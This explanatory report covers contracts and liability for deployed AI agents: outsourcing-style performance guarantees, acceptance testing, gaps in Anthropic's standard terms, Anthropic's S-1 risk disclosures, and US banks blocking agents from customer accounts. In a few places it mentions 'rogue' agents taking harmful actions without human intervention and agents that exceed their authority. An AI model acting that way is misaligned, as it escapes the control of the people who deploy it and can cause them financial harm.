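A software licence mainly gives the customer access to a product. Anthropic's business terms, for example, provide the service "as is", with no promise that the output is accurate. A company can instead outsource a whole function. Mayer Brown explain that the supplier then runs the process and commits to business outcomes. In return, the customer gives up some control. A company can also hire an integrator and stay in charge of the project.

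Even when a company keeps its own agent, its lawyers can borrow promises about performance from outsourcing contracts. Mayer Brown distinguish four kinds, each with an example here from the lender's case:

- **Implementation:** the integrator will connect the agent to the loan system by 1 March.
- **Operation:** someone will respond to a serious fault within an hour, day or night.
- **Agent performance:** the agent will decide at least 97% of test cases correctly.
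- **Business outcome:** the average borrower will get an answer within two days.

The last kind is the most useful to the lender and the hardest to obtain. The integrator will point out that it cannot meet a two-day target if the lender's staff take a week to grant it access to the loan files. Mayer Brown suggests listing such dependencies in the contract. The integrator is then excused only if it reports the problem promptly, continues unaffected work and shows that the problem caused the delay.

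Agents can answer the same question differently each time, so one successful demonstration proves little. Mayer Brown suggests testing performance statistically on an agreed set of cases. Suppose the lender tests the agent on 500 past requests and it gets 12 wrong. It scores 97.6%, which passes the 97% target. But with a sample of that size, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 95.9% to 98.6%, so the agent might still miss the target in use. A larger test, or a second one after three months, would give the lender more confidence.

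Payment terms can also affect how the agent treats people. In Mayer Brown's example, a company gains $100 a month for every second cut from a process and pays the integrator half of that as a bonus. At the lender, a bonus based only on speed would reward the integrator for removing the checks that catch old payroll data. The lender should pay the bonus only if the rate of wrong refusals stays below an agreed limit.

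### Recommended clauses that standard terms leave out

Compared with this advice, Anthropic's main business terms lack several protections that the lender would want:

- **Logs:** the customer owns its inputs and outputs, but the terms give it no express right to records of how the agent reached a decision.
- **Outside claims:** the indemnity covers only intellectual property.
- **Realistic caps:** the limit takes no account of the harm the agent could do.
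- **Changes to the model:** Anthropic must give notice of new terms and prices, but the main terms do not mention notice of a new model.
- **Investigations:** the customer must answer reasonable questions about its use of the service, while Anthropic makes no matching promise to help find out why an agent failed.

The contract also incorporates product-specific and data protection terms, which a customer should check before assuming that a right is missing. A company that buys a finished agent needs the clause on logs more than one that builds its own, because the buyer depends on the seller for records of what the agent does, while the builder can make many of those records itself.

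Older technology contracts often give customers few rights to understand, suspend or override an AI agent, according to Clifford Chance. The law firm also considers it contradictory for a contract to make the customer solely responsible for legal compliance when the supplier largely controls how the agent behaves.

### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator on 26 October, before a planned sale of shares. Companies must disclose the risks of buying their shares and tend to list anything that might go wrong, so the warnings are not predictions. Risks take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to Ortutay's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). One listed risk is that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention".

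A month earlier, journalists had seen a prospectus in which Anthropic warned that customers and users could bring claims over rogue agents under an uncertain legal framework, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* adds that Anthropic considers it unsettled when, or whether, an agent's action legally binds the person or organisation that deployed it. Anthropic is also unsure whether the law will treat such actions as a product, a service or something else, and it warns that its liability caps may not be "enforceable or adequate".

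This is compatible with terms that make customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, because those terms allocate responsibility only between Anthropic and the customer. If a customer's agent orders 500 chairs by mistake, Anthropic's contract with the customer cannot determine whether the seller is entitled to payment.

A liability cap in a customer's contract cannot limit claims by a government. Blycha and colleagues describe a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

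Regulators have not settled who should pay either. Free Press Journal reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, rejected the idea of agents that "break loose" and suggested that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct them. But he also asked whether an innocent user should be liable for a result nobody foresaw. Standard terms assign liability to the user most clearly in that case.

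### Banks that keep agents out

Some American banks have dealt with the uncertainty by refusing to let outside agents act in customers' accounts. Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Citi does not allow outside agents to log in or make transactions on its digital banking platforms. Customers can still give some services read-only access to their data.

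Bank of America is limiting agents' access to consumer deposits while it develops protocols to establish who is liable for payments that AI authorises. It wants a human to approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan Chase has said it will block agents from client accounts, and Radar Digital's *U.S. banks block AI agents in customer accounts* (2026) names Morgan Stanley as another bank doing so.

Liability is only one of the reasons banks restrict agents. *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (Abdullahi, 2026) emphasises security, and Radar Digital report that some customers give agents their passwords. A bank may then be unable to tell the agent from the customer. Banks could also lose money. According to Albu, they have told regulators that agents could move idle deposits into products that pay more interest. This would benefit customers at the banks' expense,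 so the restrictions are weak evidence of how dangerous agents are.

An imputation clause alone may not satisfy a bank. Chase's terms already make customers responsible for agents that exceed their authority, yet JPMorgan Chase still chose to block AI agents. A clause may let the bank win a dispute over a missing $6,000, but the bank still has to investigate the payment and deal with an angry customer.

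Under these restrictions, an agent with access to the borrower's Citi account could warn her that a loan payment is due, but she would have to make the payment herself through the bank's website or app.

### Which clauses survive negotiation

A customer's chance of changing the standard terms depends largely on how much it spends. Clifford Chance expects companies that pay substantial sums, or buy a lot from the same supplier, to get better terms, while buyers of off-the-shelf tools may not get any changes. Negotiation is also expensive. Legal fees of $40,000, for example, would be a third of the lender's $120,000 annual fee but less than 1% of a $6 million contract.

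A smaller customer's legal duties can give it some leverage. According to Clifford Chance, the contract must at least let the customer meet its regulatory obligations. A bank that cannot lawfully use an agent without certain records can tell the provider so, and a provider that wants banks as customers has a reason to agree to supply them.

Anthropic may also adapt its use restrictions for certain government customers, and US federal agencies that buy through the reseller Carahsoft get a separate version of its *Commercial Terms of Service*. Federal law generally prevents agencies from promising open-ended indemnities, so they probably could not accept the ordinary terms unchanged.

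Giving a customer access to logs costs the provider little and adds little risk, so it should be easier for the customer to obtain than an uncapped indemnity. Mayer Brown expect liability to be difficult because the integrator's fees may be small compared with the possible harm, and neither side can model the risk well. They think arguments about liability may determine the whole structure of a deal until market standards develop.

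Clauses that help only the affected person are probably the easiest to negotiate away. The borrower takes no part in the negotiation, and the lender may prefer to use its bargaining power to get a higher cap for itself. The lender has more reason to ask for clauses that protect the borrower if a regulator requires them, or if wrongly refused borrowers can sue it.

There is barely any public evidence to test these expectations about negotiated contracts, because companies usually keep such contracts confidential. Published terms show only a provider's opening offer. Law firms see the final agreements, but neither Clifford Chance nor Mayer Brown reports how often customers win a given clause. We therefore can't tell whether a large bank has full access to logs and a liability cap of ten times its fees, or tried to get both and failed. Disputes may not reveal much either, since Anthropic's business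 terms send most of them to arbitration, which is usually private.
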